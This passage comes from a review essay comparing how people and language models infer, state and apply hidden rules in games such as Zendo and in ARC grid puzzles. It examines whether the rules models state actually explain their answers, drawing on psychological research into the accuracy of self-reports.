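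On turn 12, the model overlooked a "yes" that ruled out its hypothesis that the words had to contain an "o", since "chair" and "car" don't. It guessed that hypothesis anyway, explaining that all three words contain the letter. It had another chance on turn 14, when it knew that furniture fit the rule and natural objects didn't, but it never guessed "man-made objects" and lost after 20 turns.

Louapre (2026), in *Can LLMs Play the Game of Science?*, had 12 models play Eleusis, a card game in which players try to work out a secret rule. The models differed widely in how readily they committed to a guess, from overcautious to reckless. Some of the stronger models reached the right hypothesis, then abandoned it or ran out of turns before guessing. Their final result would be the same if they had never tested their first hypothesis, but the reason for failing would be different. How readily a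 model commits can therefore affect its score separately from its ability to find the rule.

The required format may also make the hypotheses look more orderly than the process behind them. Bertolazzi and colleagues told models to write the three items before the hypothesis. A model that follows this order without reasoning first chooses its items before it writes the hypothesis they are meant to test. It may then write a hypothesis that suits the items, much as Hislop's students named an animal they had just seen. The model must also state a hypothesis even when it has none or is weighing several.

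### People and models playing Zendo

*Playing ZendoWorld* (2026) compares models with people on a computer version of Zendo, a game in which players try to find a hidden rule about arrangements of blocks. Players first see one arrangement that fits the rule and one that doesn't. They then build their own and predict whether each will fit. They may guess the rule only after a correct prediction, and a wrong guess gets them a counterexample. The game ends when they find the rule or have seen 30 arrangements.

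Nineteen people from the researchers' institution played games with six hidden rules and won 44 of 60, or 73 percent. OpenAI's GPT-5 mini won 12 of 30 games, or 40 percent, with the same rules. Seven of the ten people who played with the rule "same number of blue pieces and red pieces" found it, but GPT-5 mini never did in five attempts.

On the full set of 22 rules, which the people didn't play, GPT-5 mini won 44.5 percent of its games. In the same study, published in July 2026, two more powerful models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8, won 45.5 percent and 18.2 percent. Part of the difficulty was seeing the blocks correctly. GPT-5 mini won 57.6 percent of its games when it received written descriptions instead of pictures.

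People predicted only 54 percent of the answers correctly, little better than chance. An agent that was based on the earlier Zendo model by Piriyakulkij and colleagues and used GPT-5 mini to suggest hypotheses predicted 75 percent correctly but won only 14 percent of its games. Good predictions therefore don't guarantee that a player knows the rule. Poor predictions aren't necessarily a bad sign either, because players choose which scenes to predict. The most informative scene is one that seems equally likely to fit the rule or break it, and a player who always built such scenes would get about half of the predictions right.

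The researchers also estimated how much each scene could reveal by checking whether the most probable rules that still fit the evidence classified it differently. After about ten examples, the scenes that GPT-5 mini and the Bayesian agent built revealed almost nothing. Scenes built at random were more informative. In the original Zendo model, choosing scenes to distinguish between the current hypotheses had worked better than building them at random. But that method depends on having good hypotheses, and a scene that distinguishes between several wrong ones may provide little evidence about the right one.

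After a nearly correct guess, both people and models tended to overcorrect in response to a counterexample and move further from the rule. When the rule was "at least three red pieces and exactly one pyramid", one person and GPT-5 mini each came very close by their seventh guess, but their later guesses were further from it.

Models can test hypotheses well in simpler settings. *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists* (2026) describes a task in which adults and models had to find out which items affected a machine, and whether one was enough or several had to be present together. Both chose tests that steadily narrowed the possibilities. The set of items was fixed and there were only two kinds of rule, so they didn't have to invent hypotheses, a step at which players of ZendoWorld often went wrong.

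### Finishing a task without learning the rule

*Learning Mental Models From Unreliable Evidence* (Qin, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed an experiment in which 100 children aged 7 to 10 had five minutes to open five boxes with 13 keys. A teacher in a video had told them to match the colours, which worked only for the red box. The correct rule was to match the number on the key to the number of shapes on the box. Sixty-six percent of the children opened all five boxes, but only 15 percent then used the correct rule to choose keys for new boxes.

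The researchers did not ask the children to state a rule but inferred it from the keys the children chose for new boxes, much as Levine inferred hypotheses from blank trials. Only 26 children showed no clear preference for any rule, so most of those who missed the right rule seem to have followed a different one.

The researchers gave a text version of the task to language models, which had to write each hypothesis as a short computer program that predicts whether a given key opens a given box. Because a program makes a definite prediction for every key and box, anyone can check which predictions are wrong. In one game, GPT-5.2 opened every box and finished with a program that matched numbers if the key had a number and colours if it didn't. The model had found the right rule but kept part of the teacher's rule, so its program gets two of the 65 combinations of key and box wrong. It predicts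 that the purple key opens the purple box and that the blue key opens the blue box.

In another game, GPT-5.2 wrote a program that listed the number of shapes on each of the five boxes. The program was right about all 65 combinations but would not have worked for a sixth box. On its next attempt, the model replaced the list with the general rule. DeepSeek V3.2 also opened the boxes but never found that rule, even when the researchers described every side of every box and made the keys work reliably.

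Qin and colleagues also had models choose keys without stating a hypothesis. With reliable keys and full descriptions, the models consistently opened all the boxes in fewer than 15 attempts. Opening the boxes is therefore weak evidence that a model has inferred a general rule.

A model can also state a rule correctly and still fail to apply it. In *ExplorationBench* (September 2026), AI agents explore invented worlds and report the rules they find. Agents that reported the rules accurately generally performed well. In 13 of the 15 runs that ended with at least 50 percent accuracy, the agent had reported two important rules correctly, while in five of the eight runs that ended below 25 percent, it had reported neither. But in one world, AlienCode, agents made mistakes on tasks for which they had reported every necessary rule. Practice seemed to help, since agents that had explored this world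 usually did better than agents that had only been told its rules.

A stated rule can also end testing too early. *Learn2Play Bench* (October 2026) describes a Claude Opus 5 agent in a game about combining gems. After one failed combination, the agent wrote "never combine tier-3 gems", treated its list of recipes as complete, and kept repeating the same plan. This is a single case, and the agent might have stopped experimenting without writing the rule down. But its behaviour matched what it wrote, and by avoiding those combinations it avoided the only tests that could have disproved the rule.

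## Stated rules compared with solutions to puzzles

Players of Zendo or the 2-4-6 task choose their own cases and hear only "yes" or "no" about each one. In a grid puzzle, the solver gets a fixed set of examples and has to draw a complete answer. A drawing can be wrong in many ways, so a wrong drawing often reveals more about the solver's rule than a wrong yes-or-no answer would. Researchers have also asked people and language models to state the rule behind their drawing, to check whether the two match.

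The puzzles come from the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), which the AI researcher François Chollet introduced in 2019. Each puzzle usually has two to five pairs of coloured grids, and one hidden rule transforms the first grid in every pair into the second. The solver then gets a new grid and has to produce its transformed version, cell by cell. Chollet wanted the puzzles to require only knowledge that is close to innate in people, such as a sense of objects, number and simple geometry.

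ConceptARC, which Moskvichev, Odouard and Mitchell published in 2023, is an easier collection of the same kind. It covers 16 concepts, such as "inside and outside" or "above and below". Each concept has ten puzzles with three test grids each, for a total of 480 tasks. The designers built every puzzle around one concept, so they can say which rule they meant people to find, called the *intended rule*. An *unintended rule* fits all the examples but isn't the designers' abstraction.

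### One puzzle, four rules

In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) gave ConceptARC to OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. Each answer had to contain a rule in words and a finished grid. The researchers compared these answers with unpublished data from the original ConceptARC study, in which people drew the grid on a screen and wrote down their rule.

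In the text version of a puzzle, each grid is a table of digits, with 0 for black, 1 for blue, 2 for red, 3 for green and so on. The digits are arbitrary labels, and the designers never meant their order to matter.

In one puzzle, the grids contain several objects, and the intended rule is to remove the top one and the bottom one. Four solvers gave these rules, in shortened form:

| Solver | Stated rule | Judges' label |
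|---|---|---|
| A person | Remove the top object and the bottom object | Intended |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Remove the topmost and bottommost coloured regions | Intended |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Sort the shapes by size, then by colour number, and remove the first two | Unintended |
| o3 | Remove all the smallest objects | Incorrect |

The judges called o3's rule incorrect because it didn't account for all the examples. Gemini's rule did, but only by coincidence. To see how this can happen, imagine two grids that each have three shapes of equal size, one above another:

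| | First grid | Second grid |
|---|---|---|
| Top shape | Blue (1) | Green (3) |
| Middle shape | Green (3) | Blue (1) |
| Bottom shape | Red (2) | Red (2) |
| The person's rule leaves | Green | Blue |
| Gemini's rule leaves | Green | Green |

In the first grid, the two rules give the same answer. In the second, Gemini's rule removes the middle shape instead of the top one, because blue has the lowest number. In the real puzzle, Gemini's rule failed on the test grid, so Gemini's answer was wrong.

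A similar coincidence occurred in another puzzle, where the solver had to pick out the colour in the middle of the grid. Claude's rule was to find the least frequent colours, sort them by number and return the second smallest. This produced the right answer, so a researcher who looked only at the grid would have had no reason to doubt that Claude had found the middle.

### Right grids with the wrong rule

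One member of the team labelled each rule, and a second checked the label. When four judges separately labelled the same 192 rules, any two of them agreed on 85 percent on average. The next table covers the text version, with the models set to medium reasoning effort and allowed to run code in Python, a programming language:

| | o3 | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
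| Correct grids | 75.6% | 55.0% | 60.4% | 73% |
| *Rules given with correct grids:* | | | | |
| Intended | 72.7% | 80.3% | 72.4% | 74.0% |
| Unintended | 20.9% | 9.5% | 19.7% | 3.2% |
| Incorrect | 6.3% | 9.1% | 7.9% | 4.1% |
| Missing or unclear | 0% | 1.1% | 0% | 18.8% |

o3 was slightly more accurate than people, but about 27 percent of its correct grids came with an unintended or incorrect rule, compared with about 7 percent of people's.

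The rules are also informative when the grid is wrong. In 52 percent of those cases, o3 stated an unintended rule that fit every example but failed on the test grid.

When the models saw the puzzles as pictures instead of as digits in text, they produced far fewer correct grids but often still stated the intended rule. The table shows how often each model produced the correct grid and how often it stated the intended rule, whether or not its grid was correct. The rule figures for text combine the researchers' percentages for correct and incorrect grids.

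| | Correct grid | Intended rule |
|---|---|---|
| o3, text | 75.6% | 57% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, text | 60.4% | 46% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, text | 55.0% | 57% |
| o3, images | 29.2% | 40.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, images | 5.8% | 23.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, images | 6.9% | 14.4% |

With images, the models often got the size of the grid wrong or put an object in slightly the wrong place. The judges found such visual errors in about half of o3's answers and over three-quarters of Gemini's. A model can therefore find the rule and still be unable to draw the result.

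Beger and colleagues conclude that accuracy can overstate models' abstract reasoning ability with text and understate it with images. Claude is an exception with text. It stated the intended rule about as often as it produced the correct grid, partly because some of its correct grids were marked wrong for their format. Accepting those grids would raise its accuracy to 59 percent, still close to its 57 percent for stating the intended rule.

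### What makes a rule unintended

The label "unintended" covers both rules that would fail on other grids and rules that describe the right thing in an unusual way. Sorting shapes by colour number is a rule of the first kind, because repainting the shapes changes the answer.

Some other cases are less clear. For a puzzle about inside and outside, Gemini's rule was to turn a magenta cell black if it touches a black area that extends to the edge of the grid. Connection to the edge is a reasonable definition of being outside. But the rule would leave the centre of a solid three-by-three magenta square unchanged, because that cell touches only other magenta cells. If the designers meant every magenta cell on the outside to turn black, Gemini's rule gives different results from theirs on some grids.

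In a puzzle about extracting one copy of a repeating pattern, o3 wrote a long procedure for finding the shortest repeating stretch of each row, and then did the same down the columns. The judges called this unintended because it bears no relation to the designers' concept, though it might give the intended answer on most grids people would think to draw. Klayman and Ha would count two rules that always agree as the same rule. The judges did accept some technical language, such as a rule from o3 that located the middle colour by its position in a list.

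Beger and colleagues regard unintended rules only as departures from the abstractions people use, not as mistakes. The 21 percent in the table is therefore not an estimate of how often o3 would fail on a new version of a puzzle. To estimate that, researchers would have to make new grids on which the stated and intended rules produce different outputs.

A model's score on the existing test grids doesn't always reveal that it used an unintended rule. One puzzle shows overlapping shapes, as if they were stacked, and asks about the one at the bottom. Claude instead looked for the colour that filled the smallest share of the box around it. This worked on all the examples because a partly covered shape has fewer visible cells, and it would have worked on the puzzle's other test grids too. Across the models, 71 percent of the rules that fit the examples in puzzles on this concept were unintended,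 the highest share for any concept.

### How fair is the comparison with people?

People saw pictures, while the models in the main comparison saw digits, so people could not have sorted shapes by colour number. Beger and colleagues acknowledge that people might take the same shortcuts if they worked from digits, but no one has tested this. They also found that people's rules more often contained words such as "object" and "shape", while the models' rules more often contained words such as "cell" and "row". The difference in format could partly explain this too.

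The image version is a closer match, and o3 did no better there. It gave an unintended or incorrect rule for 30 percent of its correct grids. But it had only 140 correct grids, and it could use Python to turn the pictures back into numbers. In some of the apparent shortcuts, o3 may also have applied the intended rule to a grid it had misread.

A bigger problem is that for 19 percent of people's correct grids, the judges couldn't label the rule because it was missing or unclear. Leaving these grids out raises the share with unintended or incorrect rules from 7 to 9 percent. If all the unlabeled rules had been unintended or incorrect, the share would be 26 percent, almost the same as o3's. That is very unlikely, since someone who types a careless description may well have understood the puzzle. Still, the true gap could be much smaller than 20 points.

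The original study also kept no rules for people's wrong grids, so nobody can tell how often people found the intended rule but made a mistake in drawing, or how often they followed a rule that fit every example but failed on the test, as o3 did in half of its wrong answers. However, for 476 of the 480 tasks, at least one person stated the intended rule and drew the correct grid.

The models' rules also varied between runs. The researchers ran each model three times on 48 of the tasks. Its overall percentages hardly changed, but the rule for a given task got the same label all three times in only 54 to 56 percent of cases. On another run, Gemini might therefore have removed the top and bottom objects instead of giving its rule about colour numbers. Some of this variation may come from the judges, who didn't always agree about the same rule.

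### Does the stated rule explain the grid?

The comparison assumes that the stated rule is related to how the model got its answer. Beger and colleagues found that the rule described the grid that came with it in 92 to 98 percent of cases, depending on the model and the format. They take this as evidence that the rules are reasonable stand-ins for the models' reasoning.

A match at that rate shows that the models were not stating rules at random, but it is weaker evidence that the rules produced the grids. Hislop's students gave rules that agreed with 98 percent of their choices, yet those rules left out a cue the students had used.

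The order of the answer also doesn't show whether the rule guided the grid. The models wrote the rule before the grid, but all three had already reasoned at length before writing either one. A model might have worked out the grid during that reasoning and then looked for a rule to describe it.

Many correct grids also match more than one rule. When Claude returned the colour in the middle, its answer fit both the intended rule and its own odd rule about frequencies and numbers. If it had used one rule and stated the other, the check would not have detected the difference. A wrong grid that matches the stated rule is better evidence that Claude used that rule, because fewer rules lead to any particular mistake.

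A stricter test changes something in the input that should matter under one rule but not another. Beger and colleagues tried something like this with a later model, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, by replacing the ten digits with symbols such as "?" and "&". The puzzles stayed the same, so a solver who used only shapes and positions should have done equally well. In two runs on the original ARC's public evaluation puzzles, GPT-5.2's accuracy fell from 77 and 81 percent to 63 and 67 percent.

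The model may have been relying on the digits' numerical values. It may also have been worse at reading grids made of symbols because it had seen many puzzles in the usual format during training. The experiment measured only accuracy, so its results don't connect a particular stated rule to a particular answer.

### Reconstructing people's rules from their mistakes

People's wrong grids can be informative even if nobody asked them for a rule. *Exploring Human Behavior During Abstract Rule Inference and Problem Solving* (Ahn, Do and colleagues, 2026) points out that several earlier studies did collect verbal rules. In one of them, some participants described how to solve a puzzle and others tried to solve it from the description alone, which tests whether the description contains everything a solver needs. But in most of these studies, each person solved only a few puzzles.

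Ahn and colleagues instead gave 75 puzzles to 260 people and recorded every change they made to the grid, with its timing. They call the collection CogARC. In the larger of two experiments, 220 people had up to three attempts at each puzzle and solved 80 percent of those they completed.

Many of the wrong answers were identical. In one puzzle, people had to find connected groups of fewer than three tiles of the same colour and turn them green, and two particular wrong grids came up repeatedly. In a puzzle about completing a pattern, 54 people got the right answer on their first attempt, but three wrong grids together were more common than the right one. Careless slips would have produced many different wrong grids, so these people had probably misread the examples in the same few ways.

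Unlike the final grids, the recordings show that some people went straight to a common wrong answer, while others reached it after trying something else and starting again. People also looked at harder puzzles for longer before making their first change (a correlation of 0.69 across puzzles), but the number of unnecessary changes was unrelated to difficulty. This is what one would expect if people mostly settle on a rule before they start to draw. Ahn and colleagues didn't ask people to state their rules, so they can't say what the rules were.

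LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale*, describe a method for working backwards from a wrong grid to a rule. They used answers from more than 1,700 people to the 800 public ARC puzzles, and removed grids that looked like slips, such as those with only one or two wrong cells. The method has four steps:

1. Start with a short program that solves the puzzle correctly.
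2. Show a language model the program and a person's wrong grid, and ask it to change a few lines so that the program would produce that grid.
3. Run each changed program and keep those that do produce it.
4. Run the programs that are left on the puzzle's examples to see which ones they fit.

The method found at least one program for 49 percent of the wrong answers. In one puzzle, the correct rule is to colour the odd shape out red and the others blue. The most common wrong answer matches a program that colours the rightmost shape red. That rule works for the first two examples but fails on the third.

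Of the wrong answers that the method could reproduce, 21 percent came from programs that fit some of the examples but not all. These programs were more likely to fit the first examples than the last ones. People may find a rule that explains the first example or two and stop checking. Forgetting is an unlikely explanation, because the examples stayed available throughout. But puzzle designers may also tend to put simple examples first and exceptions later, so a rule that ignores the exceptions would fit the early examples anyway.

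The programs behind wrong answers were also simpler than the correct ones. For the half of the puzzles that came with handwritten solutions, they were on average 19 percent shorter than those solutions. The method tends to shorten programs, so LeGris and colleagues also applied it to correct grids, where the programs were only 5 percent shorter. In one puzzle, for example, solvers had to work out which of eight rotations and reflections fit the surrounding cells, and some people seem to have simply flipped the picture.

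One good reason to doubt that a given program was the person's rule is that 77 percent of the programs fit none of the examples. It would be odd for so many people to adopt a rule that contradicts every example they saw. Some may have had a better rule but applied it badly, in which case the program describes what they did to the test grid rather than the rule they had in mind.

The second reason is that different programs can produce the same grid. LeGris and colleagues tested the method on 148 artificial errors, which they had made by changing programs, so they knew which program had produced each grid. With enough changes allowed, the method reproduced all but one of the grids, but it found the program that had produced the grid only about two-thirds of the time. Most of these errors came from changing a single line, and the rules behind people's mistakes are presumably harder to recover.

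Rules that fit every example but still give the wrong answer accounted for 1.7 percent of the errors the method reproduced. For Qwen3.5-27B, the best model LeGris and colleagues tested, the figure was 6.7 percent on the puzzles they used to compare people and models. Both figures are far below o3's 52 percent in the ConceptARC study. The models and puzzles were different, but the method probably also misses many such rules, because it stays within a few changes of the correct program and can't make it longer. It is therefore unlikely to find a rule such as sorting shapes by colour number.

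LeGris and colleagues reconstructed the programs from the grids alone, although the study that collected the 1,700 people's answers also asked for written rules. An obvious next step would be to compare the programs with those rules.

### Rules that models state but can't apply

The models given images in ConceptARC often stated the intended rule but drew the wrong grid. *Phenomenal Yet Puzzling* (Qiu, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) found a wider gap in GPT-4 on tasks without images. In one task, GPT-4 saw 14 examples of commands made of invented words, such as "dax", with their translations. It wrote grammar rules for translating new commands, and a conventional program applied them. The program solved more than 80 percent of the problems, while GPT-4 solved almost none when it applied the rules itself.

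A problem counted as solved only if every new command came out right, so a few errors per problem would be enough to cause much of this drop. Even so, GPT-4 evidently could write rules that it couldn't follow reliably. People can have the same problem. Hislop's volunteers sorted pictures badly when they used their own descriptions of a chair.

Qiu and colleagues also noticed a difference in wording between people and GPT-4, which Beger and colleagues later found in newer models. For a puzzle that works like the video game Tetris, one person wrote that the object drops and that any full row disappears, while GPT-4 described which digits to replace depending on their neighbours. When a rule failed, GPT-4 tended to amend it instead of looking for a new idea. For example, it changed a rule to remove the value 2 into a rule to remove the value 6 if present and the value 2 otherwise.

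A system that uses a computer program to apply its rules can solve a puzzle without stating a correct rule. Parab, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Analysis of Error Sources in LLM-based Hypothesis Search for Few-Shot Rule Induction*, studied such a system on puzzles about lists of numbers. A language model writes 64 hypotheses in English, condenses them to eight, and turns each into code. It then runs the code on the examples and corrects it up to three times. The 64 hypotheses included a correct one in 46 percent of trials, but the system got the right answer in 62 percent.

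When a correct hypothesis remained at the last stage, the code gave the right answer 96 percent of the time, so applying a rule was no longer much of an obstacle. But when none of the hypotheses was correct at either stage, the code was still right 37 percent of the time. The model could use the examples to find and fix errors in its code, even when the hypothesis was wrong. Some programs may also have been wrong in general but right about the one list Parab and colleagues used as a test. In either case, the stated hypothesis is a poor description of what solved the problem.

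### Hero's Journey

In these studies, a solver applies a rule in a single step. Zheng, Misra and colleagues (2026) built Hero's Journey, a text adventure in which players have to act on a rule over several steps. The player reads accounts of earlier heroes who defeated guardians, then has to defeat a new one. In one version, the guardian's class determines the size of the weapon that works, and the guardian's role determines its colour. In others, the rule concerns an extra step, such as performing a ritual before or after buying the weapon. The accounts always contain enough information to work out the rule.

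The success score takes speed into account, because a player could also try every weapon in turn. If trying everything would take *n* attempts and the player succeeds on attempt *t*, then

efficiency = (*n*/*t* − 1) ÷ (*n* − 1)

Efficiency is 1 for success on the first attempt and 0 for success on the last possible attempt. With four options, success on the second attempt scores 0.33. The researchers multiplied the average efficiency of successful games by the share of games won. They also asked for the rule and used a language model to compare each answer with the true rule.

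Six models played 20 versions of each of eight tasks. Across the 48 combinations of model and task, the success score and the rule score had a correlation of 0.54. For people, the correlation was 0.85. These are three of the tasks, with both scores on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Task | Player | Success | Stated rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class sets the weapon's size, role sets its colour | GPT-OSS-120B | 0.91 | 0.80 |
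| | People | 0.75 | 0.79 |
| Class sets the weapon, but one role overrides it | Gemini-3.1-Flash | 0.60 | 0.00 |
| | People | 0.78 | 1.00 |
| Class sets the extra step, role sets its timing | GPT-OSS-120B | 0.03 | 0.42 |
| | People | 0.57 | 0.57 |

In the second task, Gemini did fairly well without being able to state the rule. In the third, GPT-OSS-120B could often state at least part of the rule but almost never used it successfully.

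Copying explains some of the puzzles that players solve without knowing the rule. A player who doesn't understand the rule can still pick a weapon from one of the accounts, and there may be only a few weapons to choose from. Zheng and colleagues found that in one task, models did best when they saw too few of the accounts to work out the rule. The models' success rose and fell with the chance that a weapon picked at random from the accounts would be the right one.

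Acting on the rule is a separate difficulty. When Zheng and colleagues asked GPT-5.4-mini which extra step a guardian required, its accuracy was 0.27 higher than its success score in the game.

The contrast between 0.54 and 0.85 is hard to interpret. Only seven people took part, and each played one version of each task. They also stated the rule after playing, when they had seen which weapon worked, whereas the models stated it in a separate conversation that contained only the accounts. People could therefore have based their rules on the same experience that helped them succeed, which would raise the correlation. The models' correlation is between averages, and a generally stronger model will tend to score higher on both measures, so it doesn't show that a model was more likely to win the particular games in which it had understood the rule.

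### Why high scores don't identify the rule

Scores on ARC have risen quickly since researchers collected most of these rules. LeGris and colleagues, citing the leaderboard in October 2026, describe the most capable models as close to the maximum score on the original puzzles. The newest version of the test, which the ARC Prize Foundation introduced in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), replaces the puzzles with small games that come without instructions, all of which people can solve. Buntz (2026) reports in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter* that every leading model scored below 1 percent when the test came out in March 2026. By September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had reached 62.7 percent with the standard test software and 99.9 percent with software that preserves its hidden reasoning from one step to the next.

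The same model got both of those scores, so a lower score needn't mean that a model is worse at finding rules. A high score doesn't identify the rule either, because it is only a count of correct grids or completed levels. A solver doesn't need to put a rule into words to solve puzzles. The Tiny Recursive Model, a network with about 7 million adjustable values, produces only grids, and it solves about 45 percent of the original kind of puzzle, according to ARC Prize.

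The games leave a longer record than a single grid. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examines 160 recordings of two models, with every action shown next to the model's written reasoning. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that a later model, GPT-6 Astra, wrote down how the games worked as logical rules, in its own shorthand. Researchers could compare those rules with the model's moves, much as Beger and colleagues compared rules with grids.

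## What people can and cannot report about their own learning

Hislop's students sorted cartoon cards better than their stated rules could explain. They may never have known what they were basing their choices on, or they may have known it briefly and left it out because Hislop's question led them to describe the card instead. Psychologists have long argued over how often people don't know their own reasons and how often researchers have asked badly.

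### Explaining a choice as an onlooker would

In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, the best-known case against self-reports, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argued that people usually explain a judgment by looking for a plausible reason, based on general beliefs about what makes people act, rather than by looking back at how they made it. Someone who says they enjoyed a party because of the guests may only be saying why people enjoy parties, after quickly checking that the people they most dislike weren't there. Such an explanation can be right, but a stranger could have given it too.

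In one of Nisbett and Wilson's experiments, 52 shoppers said which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. They preferred the pair on the far right to the pair on the far left by almost four to one. Nobody gave position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied its influence when the interviewer suggested it. Nisbett and Wilson argue that shoppers overlooked position because, unlike knit or weave, it does not seem a sensible reason for liking stockings.

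This result suggests that people can miss an influence, but it doesn't show where their explanations come from. Nisbett and Bellows addressed this question in an experiment that added observers. Women read a long file about an applicant for a counselling job. The file varied in whether it described the applicant as attractive, whether it praised her academic record, and whether it mentioned that she had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk or a serious car accident. Some readers also expected to meet her. All the women rated her on four qualities and then said how each of these five factors had affected each rating.

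The researchers calculated the actual effects by comparing readers who had a particular piece of information with readers who didn't. The observers never saw the file. They only said how each factor would affect their opinion of somebody. In the table, 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none:

| Rating | Readers' reports and observers' predictions | Readers' reports and actual effects |
|---|---|---|
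| Intelligence | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| Liking | 0.89 | −0.31 |
| Sympathy for clients | 0.84 | 0.14 |
| Flexibility | 0.77 | 0.11 |

Readers accurately reported what had affected their ratings of intelligence, but the observers' predictions were just as accurate. On the other three ratings, readers' reports bore little relation to the actual effects but still closely matched the observers' predictions. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that both groups drew on the same general beliefs. They proposed a stricter standard for awareness, under which a correct report should count only if it is more accurate than the guesses of observers who have a general description of the situation.

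The same standard is useful for stated rules. Mara looked through her pile of "yes" cards and said her rule was "red figures", although she had been sorting by the glossy ink. Anyone else looking at those cards would probably have said the same, so her answer is poor evidence of how she sorted. An unusual rule that also predicts the learner's unusual mistakes would be much better evidence, because someone who saw only the cards and the correct labels would be unlikely to think of it.

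### Objections to the experiments

Nisbett and Wilson acknowledged that shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish, and that a factor can tip a choice without being the main reason for it. They also suggested that shoppers may look at the goods from left to right and put off choosing until they have seen the later ones. In that case, a shopper who says "this pair felt softest" could be correctly describing a comparison that happened to favour the last pair she touched. She would also be right that she didn't pick it because it was on the right.

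A more basic problem with the table is that each correlation compares only five factors. With so few points, a correlation of 0.11 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.9 to 0.9. The actual effects are also averages across readers. If the spilled coffee put one reader off and charmed another, the average effect could be zero, and both would seem to be wrong about themselves even if both had described their own reactions correctly.

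In a 1978 reply, the psychologists Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller objected to the statistical tests in several of these studies. They reanalysed the Nisbett and Bellows experiment and found clear evidence that readers had some access to what had influenced them. They also complained that Nisbett and Wilson never defined the mental processes that people supposedly can't report. Nisbett and Wilson accepted that people know their sensations, their plans and what they are paying attention to, but classed these as the content of thought, not the process. Without a definition, it is hard to say what kind of accurate report would prove them wrong.

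The readers' agreement with observers is also open to interpretation. A man who has burned his hand on a stove and a friend who hears about it will both blame the stove, although only the man remembers the pain. Readers and observers could likewise have reached the right answer about intelligence in different ways. Their agreement on the other three ratings is harder to explain this way, if the readers really were as wrong as the table suggests.

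A learner's hypothesis may be easier to report than its origin. Nisbett and Wilson describe a 1931 experiment by Norman Maier, in which people had to tie together two cords that hung from the ceiling too far apart to reach at once. When people got stuck, Maier casually set one cord swinging. They typically tied a weight to a cord and used it as a pendulum within 45 seconds. They could all say what their solution was, but fewer than a third mentioned the hint as its source, even after persistent questioning. Similarly, a learner who is deliberately testing "red figures" can report that hypothesis without knowing why it came to mind.

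### Thinking aloud

Smith and Miller thought researchers should ask when people have access to their own thinking, not whether they do. Ericsson and Simon (1980) based their answer in *Verbal Reports as Data* on attention and memory. People can keep only a few things in mind at once, perhaps four, and can report them while they are there. Afterwards, they can report only what they still remember. They can't report anything they never paid attention to, so if asked about it, they have to work out an answer.

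For example, somebody multiplying 17 by 45 in their head has to keep track of an intermediate result, such as 7 × 45 = 315, and can report it. Somebody adding 3 and 4 just knows that the answer is 7 and has no intermediate step to report, and the same is true of somebody recognising a familiar face.

Easy, repetitive tasks can also leave people with little to report. Ericsson and Simon discuss a 1935 experiment by Rees and Israel, in which people solved a long series of anagrams that were all scrambled in the same simple way. People picked up the pattern, and when an anagram had several solutions they chose the one that fit it, but they didn't report noticing it. They did notice when the scrambling was more complicated. Ericsson and Simon suggest that solving the easy anagrams had become automatic, so people no longer attended to the steps.

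On this account, the most reliable reports are thoughts that people voice during a task. Ericsson and Simon give the example of a learner in a concept experiment who states the hypothesis they are using. Recall immediately after a short task can also be reliable. But asking "How did you do these tasks?" after dozens of trials encourages people to come up with a theory. So does asking what they would have done in other circumstances, as Nisbett and Wilson did in some of their experiments. Ericsson and Simon conclude that the inaccurate reports came from asking people about things they had never attended to.

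The wording of the question also matters. If an experimenter asks "Did you go by colour?", a learner can say yes without remembering anything. The answer "colour" is better evidence if the experimenter asked only whether the learner went by anything in particular. An unprompted remark, such as "Another red one, so it must be colour", is better still. Ericsson and Simon make this point about the intermediate goals people set themselves when solving problems, but it applies equally to rules.

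Thinking aloud could itself change how people think. Ericsson and Simon predicted that this would depend on what people have to say:

| What people have to say | Predicted effect |
|---|---|
| Thoughts that are already in words | None |
| Thoughts they must first put into words, such as images | They may slow down, but otherwise work in the same way |
| Reasons, or details they would normally ignore | They may do the task differently |

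Karpf tested the second prediction in 1973, with pairs of letters much like Levine's. The letters differed in eight ways, and the answer always depended on one of them. Forty people thought aloud and 20 worked in silence. The two groups did not differ reliably in the number of problems they solved, but the people thinking aloud took about 50 percent longer. Similar scores don't prove that both groups reasoned in the same way, but researchers who compared individual steps in other tasks, such as proving theorems in logic, also found little difference.

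Giving reasons changes performance. In a 1962 experiment by Gagné and Smith, people moved a stack of disks from one peg to another without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. Those who had to give a reason for every move found more efficient solutions and later did better on a harder version. Wilder and Harvey found that giving reasons silently also reduced the number of moves, so the benefit came from thinking of reasons rather than saying them aloud.

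Experiments on whether stating a rule helps people learn have had mixed results. In a 1967 experiment by Bower and King, people who stated their hypothesis before classifying each item did better than a silent group, but only on the first problem. Several other experiments found no effect, and Hislop's students sorted less accurately when they had to choose a rule first. One possible reason for the difference is that Bower and King had told people which two features mattered, so stating a hypothesis directed their attention to those features, while Hislop's cards were full of irrelevant details that were easy to name. In a 1965 study by Phelan, people also tended to describe pictures using different features from the ones that defined the concept they had learned.

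Reports made while thinking aloud can be accurate and still leave things out. Ericsson and Simon note that people tend to fall silent when a task becomes demanding, which may be just when they are changing their hypothesis. So a learner who never mentions a cue may still have used it.

### Learning a grammar without being able to state it

In 1967, the psychologist Arthur Reber introduced a task in which people seemed to learn rules they couldn't report at all. Participants memorised strings of letters such as VXVS and TPTXVS. They found out only afterwards that the strings followed a set of rules, called an artificial grammar. They then judged whether new strings followed the same rules, and did better than chance although they couldn't say what the rules were. Reber called this implicit learning.

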